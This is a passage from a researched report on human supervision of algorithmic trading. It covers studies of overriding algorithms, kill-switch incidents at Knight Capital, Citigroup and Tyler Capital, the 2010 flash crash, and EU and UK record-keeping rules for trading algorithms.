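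In the third week, students chose whether to have the algorithm's help. Only 37% did, although 68% had earned more in the week with the algorithm than in the week without it. Among students who could override the algorithm, 40% chose its help, compared with 33% of those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gaudeul and Giannetti recommend letting people override algorithmic advisers, because this attracts users and reduces their gains only slightly. By their figures, though, allowing overrides makes little difference overall. Without overrides, the trading algorithm improved the score by 0.48 and 40% of students chose to keep it, for an average gain of 0.19 per student offered it. With overrides, the improvement was 0.38 and 43% chose to keep it, for an average gain of 0.17. This rough comparison assumes that people who choose the algorithm benefit as much as those who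 have to use it.

Overrides also had little chance of improving results in the experiment. The algorithm used the same probabilities that generated the prices, so students had no useful information that it lacked.

A field experiment at a fashion company found that people may overrule an algorithm more when they understand it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

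For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a learned model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. The allocators overruled the simple algorithm more often, and when they used it, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two algorithms as performing similarly.

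DeStefano and colleagues also held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended something surprising, allocators came up with an explanation of how it had reached that figure, then overrode it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". The allocators had no such explanation for the learned model's recommendations, so they tended to accept them.

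Opacity may not be the only reason the allocators accepted the learned model's recommendations. They knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the model, and they may have trusted those colleagues. Accepting an opaque model's recommendations without question is also a good policy only as long as the model has no faults.

The evidence on whether explanations help people decide when to intervene is discouraging. The Inclusive Design Research Centre summarises a series of experiments in which greater transparency made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A trading supervisor with a screen full of attributions could therefore intervene more often when the model is sound and less often when it is faulty.

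Showing people results may work better than making the model interpretable. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand* found that interpretability did not reliably increase people's trust in a model, while feedback on outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect. A trading firm could provide this feedback by regularly showing supervisors how their past overrides compared with the shadow run.

### Overrides with real money

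In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which people working with an AI do worse than the AI would alone. Some of the most detailed evidence from decisions involving real money comes from lending, where firms record both the algorithm's recommendations and what people did.

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied 4,374 lenders over 18 months on a large Chinese website where individuals lend to each other. The site's robo-adviser was a learned algorithm that estimated each borrower's risk of default and chose loans to suit the lender. Lenders could switch it on or off at any time.

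Lenders used the robo-adviser slightly less after a month in which more of its loans defaulted. When defaults doubled, use fell by about one percentage point. Lenders whose use varied more earned lower returns, whether they had mostly increased or reduced it. For an average lender with over 350,000 yuan invested, 10% more variation was associated with a loss of about 235 yuan a year.

One would expect this if lenders were reacting to chance. A few defaults in a month are weak evidence about an algorithm that aims for a good return over a longer period. But the lenders chose how often to switch, and those who switched often may have been worse investors in other ways. Ge and colleagues got similar results when they compared lenders with similar characteristics, which makes such differences a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

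Professionals did slightly better. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 small-business loans that 24 loan officers at a Chinese company approved in 2024. A machine-learning model recommended the size, interest rate and length of each loan. An officer then spoke to the borrower online, typically for half an hour, and made the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the model's terms would have earned, in effect a shadow run.

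The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan for the model's, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. The average gain was 0.21% of the amount lent, with a standard deviation of 6.2%.

Much of the gain may have come from lending more. The officers approved credit limits that were 27% higher on average than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and over longer periods. Chen and colleagues found that loan size was the main source of the difference in profit. A larger loan can earn more even if the officer judges the borrower no better than the model does. The shadow run also required assuming that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on the model's terms.

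A firm needs many overrides before it can judge whether they help. With an average gain of 0.21% and a standard deviation of 6.2%, the gain is two standard errors above zero only after about 3,500 decisions. A trading desk whose overrides were equally variable, and which made one each working day, would need 14 years to make that many, so few supervisors can learn from experience whether their overrides improve results.

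### When a person knows something the model does not

A person's opinion can improve a forecast even if the model is more accurate. Suppose the model's forecasts of a share's return have a typical error of 2 percentage points and a trader's have a typical error of 4. If their errors are unrelated, the best combined forecast gives the trader's view a weight of

2² / (2² + 4²) = 20%

A small adjustment to the model's forecast based on the trader's opinion reduces the typical error from 2 points to about 1.8. If the trader replaces the forecast completely with that opinion, the error doubles from 2 points to 4.

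The trader's view also has to be independent of the model's. A trader who watches the same prices as the model tends to make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the best weight on the trader's view in this example falls to zero.

Sometimes, though, a trader knows a fact that is missing from the model's data. Suppose a company splits each of its shares into two, which halves the price without changing the value of anyone's holding, and the data supplier fails to adjust for it. The data shows a 50% fall, and the model generates a buy order. A trader who knows about the split should override the order completely, however good the model's record.

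People may also know things about their own firm that no model of share prices includes, such as that a client is about to withdraw money or a lender is about to demand repayment. Simons's argument for cutting Medallion's positions in 2007 likewise concerned the firm's survival, not the quality of the forecasts. Public news about a company is less useful because the price has probably already moved, and trading on non-public news may be illegal.

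The lending study supports this reasoning. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. These notes were associated with an extra gain of about 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent, at least as large as the average gain from all the officers' decisions. Officers added less value when they asked for financial data that the model had already processed, when they came from the same town as the borrower, and when they worked at the busiest times of day.

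In mid-2024 the company began to judge its officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, the officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and personal connections did less harm, but algorithm aversion and fatigue did more. Holding people responsible for results therefore does not necessarily improve all their overrides.

Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello and co-authors (2020) with firms that extend credit to their customers. Half of the lenders received more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation, and they reduced their credit risk more than the others. The benefit was greatest when the customer was a private company without social media accounts, since a model is likely to have less data about such companies.

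Some bad overrides may be predictable. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at a company whose managers could override a pricing algorithm. The managers' changes varied widely in quality and could reduce profits, especially when they had been predicted to do badly. A trading firm with enough records could use similar predictions to ask for a second opinion on doubtful overrides, though it would also need an exception for overrides based on facts that the records had never contained.

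### What evidence is there from financial markets?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare professionals' overrides of a live, learned trading algorithm with a shadow run of the same algorithm without intervention. The closest studies of real markets compare people against algorithms, or investors who follow an algorithm's signals against those who do not.

*Human vs. Machine* used records of individual trades on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange to measure the disposition effect, the tendency to take profits early and hold on to losses, among professional day traders. The effect was substantial among people, almost absent among algorithms, and harmful to performance. According to a Norges Bank blog post about the research, the human bias also varied with outside influences such as the weather. A supervisor with this bias could bring it into an algorithm's portfolio, but the people in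 this study were trading for themselves and may behave differently when they supervise a machine.

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines a robo-adviser for employee savings plans. The robo-adviser alerted savers when their portfolios had moved too far from their targets, and savers were free to ignore the alerts. Those who followed the alerts stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns.

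In *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025) compared the holdings of American share funds from 2002 to 2022 with the forecasts of a neural network they had built. After adjustment for risk, the tenth of funds whose holdings agreed most with the forecasts beat the tenth that agreed least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year. This is a correlation, and a fund can agree with the forecasts without using machine learning. The researchers also did not observe anyone overriding a model.

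According to investingLive (2026), the neural network in another paper, *Mimicking Finance*, correctly predicted about 71% of fund managers' decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, and the trades it failed to predict were more closely associated with outperformance. This is compatible with the finding of Hu and colleagues, though it may seem to favour human judgement, because a manager can break with habit and still agree with a good forecast of returns. Some of the unpredicted trades may have come from private knowledge, and others from data or models that the researchers did not have.

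The New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor during the COVID-19 pandemic, which let researchers compare trading with and without floor traders. Asparouhova and colleagues cite this research as evidence that floor traders help keep prices accurate. One of the researchers, Dominik Rösch, told the Miami Herald that algorithms "have difficulties replacing human beings in complex situations". The floor traders worked alongside algorithms rather than supervising them, but the result suggests that people sometimes contribute something algorithms lack.

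Two simulations from March 2026 reached opposite conclusions about adding people to AI stock-picking. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*, a language-model agent chose which shares a portfolio could include. Adding human analysts' recommendations lowered the best Sharpe ratio from 0.61 to 0.37, which was still above the market's 0.27. But the recommendations raised the ratio of every portfolio that used one particular method of weighting the shares, in one case from 0.11 to 0.26.

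*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found the best results when people repeatedly reviewed the work of language models that ranked Spanish shares. The models in those trials also received different instructions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. The test lasted only ten months, from April 2025 to January 2026. Without human review, the models' average return above the Spanish index was 0.58 times its annual volatility. At that ratio, distinguishing skill from luck would take about 18 years by the standard used earlier for Sharpe ratios.

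## Can a supervisor stop an algorithm in time, and is stopping safe?

An algorithm keeps trading while its supervisor tries to stop it. In the best-documented cases, people took between 14 and 45 minutes to do this, which is more than enough time for a program to build a ruinous position. After the stop, the firm still owns whatever the algorithm bought. These cases are good evidence about stopping an algorithm, but most involve hand-coded systems, so they are weak evidence about judging a learned model.

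### The steps of a halt

Suppose an algorithm starts buying $5 million of shares a minute that it should not buy. Somebody has to notice, either from an alert or from a number on a screen. They then have to diagnose the problem, but only far enough to apply the stopping rule and identify the program responsible. If the firm runs 200 algorithms and can't tell which one is sending the orders, it has to stop them all or keep looking. Someone with authority then has to approve the halt. If detection takes four minutes, diagnosis five and finding the head of the desk three, the firm owns $60 million of unwanted shares before anyone tries to stop the algorithm. A firm can save the last three minutes by letting anyone on the desk halt an algorithm and reserving the restart for senior staff.

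After the supervisor uses the kill switch, an order can still trade while its cancellation is on the way to the exchange, so the supervisor has to wait for confirmations and compare the firm's records with the exchange's. The part of the switch that blocks new orders works best outside the trading program, because a faulty program may fail to stop when instructed.

The firm still holds the $60 million of shares and can still lose money on them. The risk may even rise, because the algorithm might have hedged or reduced the position if it had kept running.

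The cost of selling the shares depends on how fast the firm sells them. Suppose selling within an hour lowers the average sale price by 2%, which costs the firm $1.2 million. If the discount is proportional to the speed of selling, spreading the sale over four hours cuts the cost to $300,000. But the price can also move during the sale. If it typically moves by 0.5% an hour, the usual gain or loss from these moves is about $170,000 for a steady sale over one hour and $350,000 over four. The slower sale is better for most firms, though a firm close to bankruptcy may have to accept the higher cost of selling quickly. The supervisor can also sell stock index futures, which are quick to trade and offset a fall in the whole market, but not a fall caused by bad news about one company.

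Stopping half of a paired trade can be worse than letting both halves through. *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty notice from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, describes such an accident at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from a rival bank, so the desk planned to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders for exceeding its size limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through with no sale to match it and pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

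### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the firm's disaster on 1 August 2012 to a hand-coded program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using the program's Power Peg function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

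In July 2012 Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and no one checked it.

When the market opened, customer orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Because it had no working counter, it kept sending orders after the customers had their shares. The system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second.

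At the open, Knight's senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Positions from several sources ended up in the same account, so staff couldn't tell where they came from. Before the open, starting at 8:01, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally did not read them.

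The technology team then looked for the cause while the program stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. It was natural to suspect the most recent change, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so they now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate how much it added to the loss. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Knight had no written procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

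By the time the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value. That averages roughly $10 million per minute of trading, but the loss did not build up at a steady rate. Some of it probably came from Knight's own effect on prices, since a firm that pushes a price up by buying will tend to find that it has overpaid once it stops. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half of all trading.

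A simple automatic limit would have worked far faster than the staff could. The positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, so a $2 million limit that could block orders would have acted in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. In a settlement announced by the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, much less than it had lost from the error.

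### How Citigroup's warnings failed

Citigroup had many more controls in May 2022 than Knight had in 2012. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives a minute-by-minute account of how a trader got past those controls by mistake. The trader used an ordinary execution algorithm that spread orders over the day. It worked as designed, but the instructions it received were severely wrong.

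On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of their value in dollars. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The trader checked the total in another box, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price of about $7,684. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and the box showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

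At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of orders. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click, as the system allowed. One soft block should have displayed the basket's total value but showed only a message that market data was missing. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final window that showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion.

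Two teams could have caught the error in the next 15 minutes. One was away on scheduled leave and had passed its duties to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds but did not escalate them. When European share prices fell, its staff phoned other desks and searched the news for the cause, not realising that their own bank was selling. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that orders had been suspended. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the danger had passed, and followed up four hours later.

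The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The controls that people could not override had worked much better, blocking or suspending about $418 billion of the original $444 billion. The slow execution algorithm also helped, since a faster one would have sold far more in 14 minutes.

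Both regulators put much of the blame on the design of the controls. The PRA observed that traders could easily click through the warnings. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The same block in London would have stopped every order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after an order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turbulence of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the error.

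A supervisor of a learned algorithm could make the same mistake as the desk that searched the news. If the algorithm's own trades are pushing the price down, its orders may look like a sensible reaction to a falling market. A useful first step is to check how much of the recent trading came from the firm itself, which requires no understanding of the model.

### Why Tyler Capital stopped a model that was working

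*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) gives the most detailed public account of a halt at a firm that trades only with machine-learning models. The firm, Tyler Capital, is a London company with about 50 staff. It has traded this way since 2014, mostly in futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and at high speed. Min and Borch had unusual access to its staff and internal reports.

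In February 2017 a ship dragged its anchor across the Atlantic seabed and cut both high-speed cables that linked Tyler to its trading server near Chicago. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not break both. The server was in the exchange's data centre and kept trading normally, but staff in London could no longer watch it closely or manage it at their usual speed.

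An automatic alert started a procedure that Tyler had written in advance, with the head of trading in charge. Staff contacted the network company and the exchange, and switched to a manual monitoring tool that the CME supplied. The tool was only slightly slower than the lost connection, but the head of trading judged it inadequate and used the kill switch almost 30 minutes after the firm learned of the outage.

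Nothing suggested that the model had a fault. Losing the connection did not make a fault more likely, but it could make one more expensive by delaying its detection. Suppose a faulty model would lose $10,000 a minute, and stopping a sound one costs $3,000 in missed profit. If staff can catch a fault within a minute, the stopping rule says they should stop the model when the chance of a fault exceeds 23%. If they would take half an hour, the threshold drops to 1%. Tyler's backup tool allowed much faster detection than that, so the case for stopping was weaker than it would have been if the firm had been unable to monitor the model.

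Monitoring also matters more for a learned model than for a hand-coded program, because someone who can read the program's rules can work out roughly what it will do while nobody is watching. Many firms defend their use of opaque models by saying that they watch the orders closely, and this defence no longer holds when they can't.

The network came back about 12 hours later. Staff checked the whole system, compared all their orders with the exchange's records, and kept a backup network running for another 12 hours. They also reviewed the causes and their own response.

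Restarting a learned model needs particular care. An input such as the price trend over the past ten seconds is meaningless if the last price is 12 hours old, so the program has to collect fresh data before it trades. If the model updates its own weights, the staff must decide whether to let it learn from the period of the outage. If somebody has closed positions by hand, the program may reopen them immediately.

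In 2018 Tyler hired an American law firm to run an exercise that simulated a worse failure, in which Tyler's strategies combined to build huge positions while the monitoring was defective. The engineers had to relax some controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers called the protections "extremely strong", though their verdict deserves some caution because Tyler was paying them. Tyler still tightened its monitoring afterwards. Min and Borch think that Tyler takes reliability more seriously than most of its peers. Even so, they consider half an hour slow for this kind of market and conclude that people need automatic controls as a backup. They also expect most firms would react faster to a failure in the trading itself.

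### What happens when many firms stop together

A halt that protects one firm can hurt the others. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy 100 shares of a company at every cent below the current price. If somebody sells 5,000 shares, the price falls by 5 cents. If eight of the ten firms have withdrawn because their data looked wrong, the same sale pushes the price down by 25 cents. If that drop triggers other investors' stop-losses, set at 20 cents below the starting price, and another 5,000 shares are sold, the total fall reaches 50 cents. The price has then dropped ten times as far, even though every firm and investor followed a sensible rule.

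Something similar seems to have happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. an American mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth $4.1 billion, through an automated program. Traders were already nervous. As Min and Borch recount, high-speed algorithms treated the selling as a sign of further falls and sold too. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen.

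Many firms' programs meanwhile stopped trading shares. High-speed firms usually buy a fast data feed directly from each exchange and check it against a slower public feed that combines them all. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for some shares fell more than 20 seconds behind on average, while its direct feeds were only about 0.008 seconds late. The two no longer matched, largely because the public data was late, so many programs paused automatically even though the fast data they traded on was nearly correct. The fall in prices also triggered firms' internal risk limits, which led them to cut back or stop.

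Such checks were probably common. *Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012) reports interviews from late 2011 with 14 senior people in the business, mostly in Europe. It found that firms stopped an algorithm when the market no longer fitted its model or when its data arrived late. This is a sound rule for each firm, but a delay at a large exchange reaches many firms at once, so they may all stop together. The interviewees also relied on business contacts to find out what was happening during an outage. This takes minutes, and a program keeps running in the meantime.

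The stopping rule helps to explain why firms withdraw more readily than is good for the market. Each firm compares the possible losses from bad data with its own cost of stopping, which may be a few minutes' profit. It has no reason to count the losses its withdrawal causes others.

### How much did the data checks matter?

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their main findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. The staffs blamed a combination of unsettled conditions and the large sale of futures, and concluded that pauses caused by data checks had not played a dominant role.

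In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) agreed about the large sale but raised doubts about the data. They examined a different delay, in public reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500. These reports arrived increasingly late from around the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules then in force required the reports to be labelled as late. Prices began to recover immediately afterwards.

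Traders may have seen stale prices, withdrawn because they didn't know what to believe, and returned when the labels cleared up the confusion. Or the rush of trading may have made some firms fall behind with their reports, in which case the delay was only a symptom. Aldrich and colleagues described their observations as preliminary and tenuous. They did not know which data feeds the algorithms used or what would make each algorithm withdraw.

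Min and Borch side with the critics of the official view, citing later work by the same researchers and by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote that failed checks "might" have shut down automated share trading on a wide scale. A stronger claim is hard to support. Heavy trading can cause both late data and falling prices, so the fact that they occurred together is weak evidence that one caused the other. The checks almost certainly removed some buyers at a bad moment, but nobody has shown how much smaller the crash would have been if those buyers had stayed.

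### The five-second pause

The futures market stopped falling after a five-second halt. An automatic safeguard at the CME suspended trading in the S&P 500 contract at 2:45:28 p.m., after the contract had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Prices rebounded almost at once and were back to their earlier level by 2:55.

Five seconds is too short for a supervisor to diagnose anything. If the pause worked, it probably did so by breaking the chain in which each program's sale prompted another's, and by giving buyers time to place orders. Several studies, including the official one, credit the pause with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the late trade reports were labelled shortly after the pause, so either event could have turned the market, and they suggest that both might have been necessary. With only one crash to examine, researchers also cannot rule out that the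 selling was about to end anyway.

The pause did not stabilize share prices immediately. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, after the futures had resumed. They sold for one cent at 2:49 and for $39.51 by 2:50. Pauses on the New York Stock Exchange had also failed to calm the market earlier in the crash. Problems at that exchange diverted orders to Nasdaq, whose systems struggled with the extra volume. Stopping one market while others stay open can therefore shift the disruption to those markets instead of ending it.

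### Which stops should be automatic?

People are best at the parts of a halt that depend on context. A trader can recognise that the firm itself is causing a price fall, as the Citigroup trader eventually did, and can decide whether to sell the remaining positions today or over a week. But people are too slow to limit a fast program's losses, and they can make a fault worse while trying to repair it, as Knight's staff did.

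Automatic limits inside a firm act in time and work without anyone having to understand the model, which makes them especially suitable for learned algorithms. The most useful ones cap the total position, the total value of a batch of orders and the rate at which orders are sent, and nobody on the desk can override them. But they can block a sound response to unusual conditions as well as a fault, and such conditions affect many firms at once.

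Firms could reduce that danger by shrinking their orders at the first sign of bad data and withdrawing only if a second check fails. In the example of the ten firms, if the eight nervous ones halve their orders, the sale of 5,000 shares lowers the price by about 8 cents, too little to trigger the stop-losses at 20 cents. A firm with strong evidence of a fault in its own system should still stop completely, because its faulty orders can do more damage than its absence.

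When an exchange pauses trading, every firm in that market stops at once, so none has to worry about being the last one still buying. After 2010, American regulators strengthened the circuit breakers that halt trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. These halts protect against a wave of selling, but they would have helped Knight much less, because its errors were spread over 154 stocks and ruined the firm without causing a general crash. Firms also still hold their positions when trading resumes. Aldrich and colleagues call for more research on how exchanges coordinate their halts and how those halts interact with data feeds.

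Min and Borch instead propose requiring market makers to stay in the market longer during turbulence. The obligations in the contracts they examined were light. The London Stock Exchange required derivatives market makers to be present for half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam had the same rule but exempted them during extreme volatility, when other traders need them most. A stricter duty would also be risky, because a firm in Tyler's position would have to keep trading with a model it could not properly watch. Min and Borch accept that any such duty must still allow firms to use the kill switch.

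Learned algorithms could make the choice between these measures harder. Models that different firms have trained on similar data may react alike to a shock absent from that data, so the firms' limits would trip together more often. Exchange pauses work even if nobody understands the models, but a model can also learn from past pauses. If prices tended to keep falling just before trading stopped, the model may learn to sell as prices approach the threshold, and so trigger the pause it predicted.

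## What must a firm be able to tell a regulator about an order?

After an unusual order, a regulator may want to know what the firm sent, which person or algorithm decided to send it, which controls applied, and why it was sent. A firm with good logs can answer the first three questions even if nobody can interpret its model. The reason is much harder to give for a learned algorithm, but none of the main trading rules in the EU, the UK, the United States or India requires a firm to record one for each order.

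| | What was sent | Who or what decided | Which controls applied | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | Detailed order records | A code for the person or algorithm | Limits, live monitoring, annual review | The regulator can ask about the strategy |
| United States | A central record of orders in shares and options | The firm and its customer; developers of algorithms must register | Limits before each order, annual review | Guidance suggests a summary of each strategy |
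| India (retail trading) | Tagged orders | A code for each algorithm | Checks by brokers and exchanges | A research report if the logic is undisclosed |

### What EU and UK firms have to record

The EU regulates algorithmic trading mainly through MiFID II, its law on investment firms. Under Article 17, a national regulator can require a firm to describe its trading strategies, limits, main controls and testing, and can request further information about its algorithmic trading at any time. A regulator may well ask why a firm traded as it did, but the firm has no duty to record the reason for every order.

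Two European Commission technical standards contain the detailed rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers how firms build, run and control their algorithms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, covers firms' reports to regulators on completed trades. The UK kept its own versions of both when it left the EU.

High-frequency firms have the strictest record-keeping duties. RTS 6 requires them to record each order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. The format has 63 fields, though many apply only to certain products. The fields cover the price, the quantity, the time, every change or cancellation, and the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. No field is set aside for the reason behind the decision, and the two that accept free text are for the client's instructions and for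 details of how to handle the order.

When an algorithm made the decision, the firm reports an identifier for it. Under RTS 22, the identifier must be unique to a set of program code or a trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never give it to another algorithm. This works well for a hand-coded algorithm, because someone can look up the identifier and read the rules that produced the order.

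A learned algorithm is harder to identify. If a firm refits its model every night, the program stays the same but the weights change, so one algorithm code could cover 250 slightly different models over a year of 250 trading days. The standard does not mention fitted weights, so a regulator could know which algorithm sent an order without knowing which version of the model it used. A firm that wants to replay the order later has to save that information too.

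RTS 6 partly fills this gap by requiring firms to record every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. In its February briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm could address this by comparing each new model with the last fully tested version, as well as with the one it replaces.

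The codes can also hide a person's part in an order. Suppose a supervisor halves an algorithm's targets, which causes the algorithm to sell 50 shares. When a person and an algorithm are both involved in executing a trade, RTS 22 requires the firm to name whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. If the firm names the algorithm, the report doesn't show that anyone intervened, and only the firm's own log of the change to the targets can.

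Even so, codes may improve supervision. Min and Borch cite research by Coombs on a 2013 German law that made firms tag their orders with a code identifying the algorithm used. The officials involved knew the law was imperfect, but it gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to the trading operation. Coombs relied on interviews with regulators, who had some reason to think well of their own work, and acknowledged that the account might seem too favorable.

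### Which controls the firm has to show

Under the "kill functionality" provision in RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to trace each order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. This is narrower than a full kill switch. Other articles require arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing the positions it leaves behind.

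While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both watch it. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At Knight Capital's average rate of 1,500 trades a second, an alert that just met the deadline would have arrived after 7,500 trades. The standard therefore also requires automatic limits on the price, value and number of orders. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on.

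The rules on overriding these limits are stricter than those on overriding the algorithm. Under RTS 6, a firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the decision and a designated person must authorise it. No comparable procedure applies when a supervisor halves an algorithm's positions, although that decision may cost the firm more.

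ESMA says that a block which a trader or the trading desk can dismiss is not a hard block, and that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting the order. For soft blocks, it recommends making traders take a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order's details. Citigroup's trader had dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click. ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to the whole of a large order as well as to the small pieces an execution algorithm splits it into.

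### How much must people understand?

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to understand, at least in general terms, how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff also need enough knowledge to follow up alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders. A compliance officer could meet this standard for a neural network by knowing its inputs, what it forecasts, how the program turns forecasts into orders and which limits apply, but that knowledge would not explain why the program bought a particular share at 10:14.

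ESMA's briefing goes further. It concludes from the duty of general understanding that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* reads this as extending the duty to understanding how AI influences decisions. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* sees a broader shift from asking whether firms have controls to asking whether they can prove the controls work.

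The briefing is not binding, and ESMA does not define "explainable". The briefing refers to systems and algorithms, not single orders. The most natural reading is that a firm should be able to describe what its model does and how people control it. Requiring firms to account for every output would rule out many models that specialist trading firms already use, and it would be odd for a regulator to do that in one sentence of non-binding guidance.

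A less noticed and possibly more demanding requirement of RTS 6 is that a firm's development and testing methods ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". For a hand-coded algorithm, the written rules show what the firm intended. The people who fit a model usually intend only that it forecast well or make money within its limits, and by that standard almost any profitable conduct would be intended. For the requirement to have some force, the firm has to write down, before trading starts, the behaviour it expects, such as a range of order rates, holding periods and cancellation rates. Supervisors can then compare the live algorithm with that description.

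Once a year, the firm must also assess its algorithms, controls and overall compliance. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to say whether they comply with each article of the standard and to take their use of AI into account. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades in the previous six months. This test shows whether the firm's systems can handle heavy volume, but not whether a learned model's forecasts will stay accurate in a market panic.

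From April 2028, the UK will cut the number of fields in a transaction report from 65 to 52, under final FCA rules described in HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR update 3 August 2026* (2026). The FCA had also proposed replacing RTS 22 with rules in its own handbook, according to a summary by Wiles. RTS 6 remains part of UK law, as the FCA's glossary entry *MiFID RTS 6* confirms. ESMA's briefing does not apply to British firms, though Deloitte suggests that they consider it.

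### Does the EU AI Act reach trading algorithms?

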